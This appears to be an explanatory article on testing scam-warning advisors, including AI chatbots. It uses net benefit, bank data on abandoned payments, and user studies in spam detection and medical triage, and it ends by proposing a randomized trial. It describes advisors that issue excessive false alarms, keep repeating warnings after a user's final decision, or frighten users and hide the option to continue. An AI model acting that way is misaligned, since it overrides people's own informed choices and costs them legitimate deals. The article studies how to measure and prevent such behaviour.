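Testers should include in losses any money that people send by another route after a warning. Frontier Economics estimates that scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though the rise began before Britain's refund rules. Testers should count victims as well as money lost. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85% of victims had long-term effects, which a refund doesn't undo.

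Misses and false alarms need separate figures, because they can offset each other in an average and make an advisor's level of caution look about right. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home.

### Net benefit

Net benefit combines both kinds of error into one score. It counts the true flags per case and subtracts the false flags per case, weighted by the odds at the action threshold *t*:

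net benefit = true flags / cases − (false flags / cases) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Medical researchers introduced the measure in 2006. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare the weight it gives to false positives to an exchange rate. If the threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk of cancer, for example, nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

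Suppose laptop buyers can only pay or walk away, and the same laptop costs £950 in a shop. The threshold is then about 16%, and losing an honest sale cancels out 150/800, or about 0.19, of the benefit of avoiding a scam. The table compares two imaginary advisors on 1,000 sales, 80 of them scams, assuming buyers always follow the advice.

| Advice | Scams flagged | Honest sales flagged | Net benefit per 1,000 sales | Value per sale |
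| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious advisor | 76 | 276 | 24 | £19 |
| Selective advisor | 60 | 46 | 51 | £41 |
| Warn every buyer | 80 | 920 | −93 | −£74 |
| Warn nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | £0 |

The cautious advisor detects 95% of the scams and the selective one only 75%, but the selective one does twice as much good. Its score of 51 means it does as much good as catching 51 scams without flagging any honest sellers.

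The ranking of the cautious and selective advisors reverses if a flag leads buyers to make the earlier £5 check instead of walking away. The threshold is then 0.7%, so false alarms hardly matter, and the cautious advisor scores 74 against 60 for the selective one. But telling every buyer to check also scores almost 74, so the cautious advisor's skill at detection adds only about 36p per sale over giving everyone the same advice.

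The two advisors are equally good at a threshold of 6.5%. Vickers and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across all the thresholds that reasonable people might have, so that nobody has to accept the developer's choice of threshold. They also describe how to subtract the cost of using the test. If two minutes with the advisor cost a buyer 40p, consulting it on 2,000 sales would cost as much as one £800 scam, so the tester subtracts half a scam per 1,000 sales from the net benefit.

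Some common measures of accuracy ignore these consequences. One scores only how well a model ranks cases by risk. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave that score unchanged, though a patient at 40% risk would then be told 4%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues against using the Brier score to judge usefulness. The Brier score can help train an advisor, but it doesn't reflect whether a decision is about a £20 textbook or a £20,000 deposit.

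### Abandoned payments

Banks could calculate net benefit from their own records, but they usually publish the number of payments that customers abandoned after a warning. ANZ (2026), one of Australia's largest banks, reported that customers abandoned more than 476,000 payments between October 2025 and June 2026 after a warning that the account name didn't match, but it did not report how many were scams. ANZ's *Unmasking scammers* (2025) cited the first 143,303 as part of the bank's fight against scammers, though many of those customers may have mistyped a name.

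Another Australian bank, NAB, reported in *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) that over two months, customers dropped payments worth A$48.5 million after alerts about unusual or suspicious transfers. NAB doesn't say what share of these payments were scams either. CommBank (2025) says its name-checking tool saved customers A$650 million, but that total includes both prevented scams and prevented mistaken payments.

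The Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) offers a rare clue to what share of abandoned payments were scams. At one bank, customers abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result, and more than 10,000 of these, or about 2%, were going to accounts listed as suspect. The true share of scams could be higher, because a list can't include an account that a scammer opened yesterday. But some of the victims may have then paid the scammer another way.

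Even with a share of 2%, the warnings are worthwhile if each scam prevented saves £800 and each abandoned honest payment costs the customer less than about £18. Correcting a misspelt name costs much less than that, but giving up the cheap laptop would cost £150. Banks therefore need to report how many customers corrected the details and paid, and how many never made the payment.

ANZ also reported that customers' scam losses fell by 24% from the same months a year earlier. The bank was making other changes too and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the fall what the name warnings achieved.

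### AI scam checkers

Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK-first AI tool to combat scams* (2025) describes a tool that the laptop buyer could use. The customer uploads a marketplace listing or a seller's messages, and the tool points out signs of a possible scam, such as a price that is too good to be true or a refusal to use the platform's secure payment. The customer then decides whether to buy.

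Starling Bank's *New AI feature detects romance scammers, investment heists and deepfake phishing attempts* (2026) states that the tool increased the rate at which customers cancel marketplace payments by 300%, to four times the original rate. The Independent reports that this figure came from the testing phase. Starling gives neither the original rate nor the share of cancelled payments that were scams.

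Suppose customers used to cancel 20 of every 1,000 payments and now cancel 80. If all 60 extra cancellations were £800 scams, customers avoided losing £48,000. If the tool only made people nervous and they cancelled at random, then at a base rate of 8%, about 5 of the 60 would be scams. Customers would avoid about £3,800 in losses but give up honest deals worth about £8,300 to them. The extra cancellations do more good than harm only if more than 16% of them are scams, which is also the action threshold.

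Customers also have to opt in, so those who use the tool are probably more suspicious than those who don't, and some would have cancelled anyway. Starling could avoid this problem by offering the tool to a random half of its customers and comparing everyone in the two halves, including people who never open it.

Like the earlier trial of warning screens on all payments, this trial would have to be very large. At the rates in the PSR data, detecting a one-fifth fall in scams would take about 2.7 million payments per group at Starling and 12 million at AIB. A chatbot developer would need only about 6,700 users per group if 5% of those who ask about a sale would otherwise lose money, and if the developer could find out what happened to them.

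### Why the test needs real people

Laboratory experiments get around the shortage of scams by using made-up ones. In one experiment, reported in *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (2025), Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues asked 295 Americans to judge four emails in a mock Gmail inbox. About half also had a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model. The researchers chose two emails that the model had classified correctly beforehand and two that it had misclassified.

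| Email | Model's verdict beforehand | People right without chatbot | People right with chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake Netflix notice | Spam (right) | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Real Amazon message | Spam (wrong) | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| Real email about a flooded bathroom | Legitimate (right) | 58.5% | 62.2% |
| Dubious remote job offer | Legitimate (wrong) | 95.5% | 96.8% |

Overall, people were right 72.5% of the time without the chatbot and 70.8% with it, which is not a significant difference. No single email showed a significant difference either, though the Amazon message came close.

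A developer who relied on user ratings would still have called this chatbot a success. Among those who used it, 86% trusted it to give accurate answers, compared with 55% of the others. Users were also about twice as likely to report learning something new.

The researchers chose emails that the model got wrong half the time, so the experiment can't show whether a good chatbot helps. It also leaves unclear how often people followed a wrong answer. For the job offer email, 89% of people agreed with the chatbot and 97% correctly called the email spam, so the chatbot probably changed its answer in many of the conversations.

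A much larger trial at Oxford tested how well members of the public could use chatbots to decide what to do about symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Each participant used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except those in the control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the problems directly to the models, and to simulated patients who consulted the models.

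| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing an action and were worse at naming conditions.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people didn't include it in their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2conditions and left the person to choose among them, though only 34% of the suggestions were right.

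Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, and users may get better questions from newer models. But the same failures could easily affect the laptop buyer, who may not think to mention that the seller refuses a viewing, or may overlook the one that matters in a list of six warning signs.

Doctors take a history before they give advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper recommends testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions before it answers. Starling's newer assistant is meant to ask such questions first. If a customer wants to send £3,000 for a new partner's plane ticket, it asks where they met and why the partner can't pay.

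Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people in such tests. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients' results only weakly predicted which problems real people would handle well, and did not predict which conditions they would recognise. Developers can still train an advisor on simulated buyers, but shouldn't use the same simulation to prove it works.

### Measuring autonomy

An advisor could prevent losses, and so score well on net benefit, by frightening people or hiding the button that lets them continue. Testers therefore need to measure autonomy separately.

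One thing to test is whether people understand the advice. After the buyer decides, the tester can ask why the advisor recommended a check, then change the facts: "Suppose you could pay when you collect the laptop. Would you still need to make this check first?" A buyer who has only memorised the warning will struggle with the second question. In the experiment by Morales Flores and colleagues, almost everyone rejected the fake Netflix email, with or without a chatbot's help, but 90% of people without the chatbot gave the sender's address as a reason, compared with 45% of those with it. Chatbot users more often mentioned the email's content, which is a weaker reason because a fraudster can easily improve it.

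To see how easy it is to decline the advice, the tester can give some participants a good reason to go ahead, such as having already seen the laptop working. The tester then records how many of them manage to pay and how long paying takes compared with cancelling. The advisor should also keep helping participants who decline its advice, for example by suggesting the safest way to pay.

Advice that respects people's values should change with what they have at stake. To test this, the tester can keep the risk at 8%, assume no check is possible, and change only what the same laptop costs elsewhere. By the earlier thresholds, the advice should be to walk away if the price elsewhere is £830 and to pay if it is £950.

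Testers can also ask people later whether they are glad they got the advice, but luck will affect the answers, as it does with user ratings. A fairer test is to tell people how many of every 100 such warnings are right and ask whether they would want the same advice next time. Even then, approval doesn't prove the advice is good, since 77% of the people who used the unhelpful spam chatbot said they would use a chatbot again to detect spam.

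Finally, error rates may differ by age. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, older people completed far fewer of the legitimate payments, and an advisor could make that worse. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) note in *Spot the Scam* that little research has examined how scam prevention affects the accuracy and confidence of younger and older adults. Testers should report misses and false alarms for each age group. They can also repeat a conversation, changing only the user's stated age. That might change how much the user can afford to lose, but it shouldn't change the estimated risk that the seller is a fraud.

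### A test with matched cases

Akesson and colleagues wrote a fraudulent and a legitimate version of each payment and ran two pilots to see how suspicious each looked. A test of an AI advisor could do the same, but hide the decisive fact at first. In both versions of the laptop sale, the seller would post the same listing, ask for a bank transfer and mention another interested buyer. If the buyer asked for a viewing, the honest seller would agree and the fraudster would make excuses. Other pairs could involve a call from the bank or a text from a son's new number.

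The test might recruit 4,200 adults, half of them aged 65 or over, and divide them at random into three equal groups. The first group would use the AI advisor, the second could use any source except the advisor, and the third would see the same short message every time, telling them to check before paying and explaining how. The third group is needed because an advisor that does no better than a fixed message isn't worth building. With 700 people from each age group using the advisor, the test could probably detect the difference if 10% of younger people and 15% of older people gave up an honest payment.

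Each person would handle six cases, of which zero, one or two would be scams, so that nobody could find the scams by elimination. A card would show what they could lose and what the alternative would cost, and their real earnings would depend on the result. Checks would use up some of their time or earnings.

Participants would write to the advisor in their own words, over as many turns as they liked. Software would play the seller and react to what the buyer did. If the buyer asked for a viewing, a fraudulent seller might offer a video call instead, or say that the bank always exaggerates.

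Another card would ask the participant to push back. Some objections would contain evidence, such as a friend having collected a laptop from the same seller last week. Others would express only impatience, such as "I need it today and I'm tired of warnings." Each kind would appear as often with scams as with honest sales. The advisor should lower its risk estimate for evidence, though perhaps not by much if it can't confirm the story, and keep the estimate unchanged when the user is only impatient. Graders would count how often the advisor dropped a necessary check without a reason and how often it kept repeating a warning after the person had made a final decision.

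As with the British payment experiment, the testers would have to adjust the results to a realistic share of scams. Suppose people with the advisor make 40 fewer payments per 100 scams than people without it, and 3 fewer per 100 honest sales. For the buyer whose alternative costs £950, the advisor is worth about £21 per sale when 8% of sales are scams, but it does more harm than good when fewer than about 1.4% of sales are scams.

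The testers should bring people back a month later to judge new cases without the advisor. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 people were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news while a chatbot helped them. According to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, a fifth of the participants gradually went from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. If people who had used the scam advisor did worse on their own than people who had seen only the fixed message, the developer would have to weigh that harm against the losses the advisor prevented before offering it to the public.
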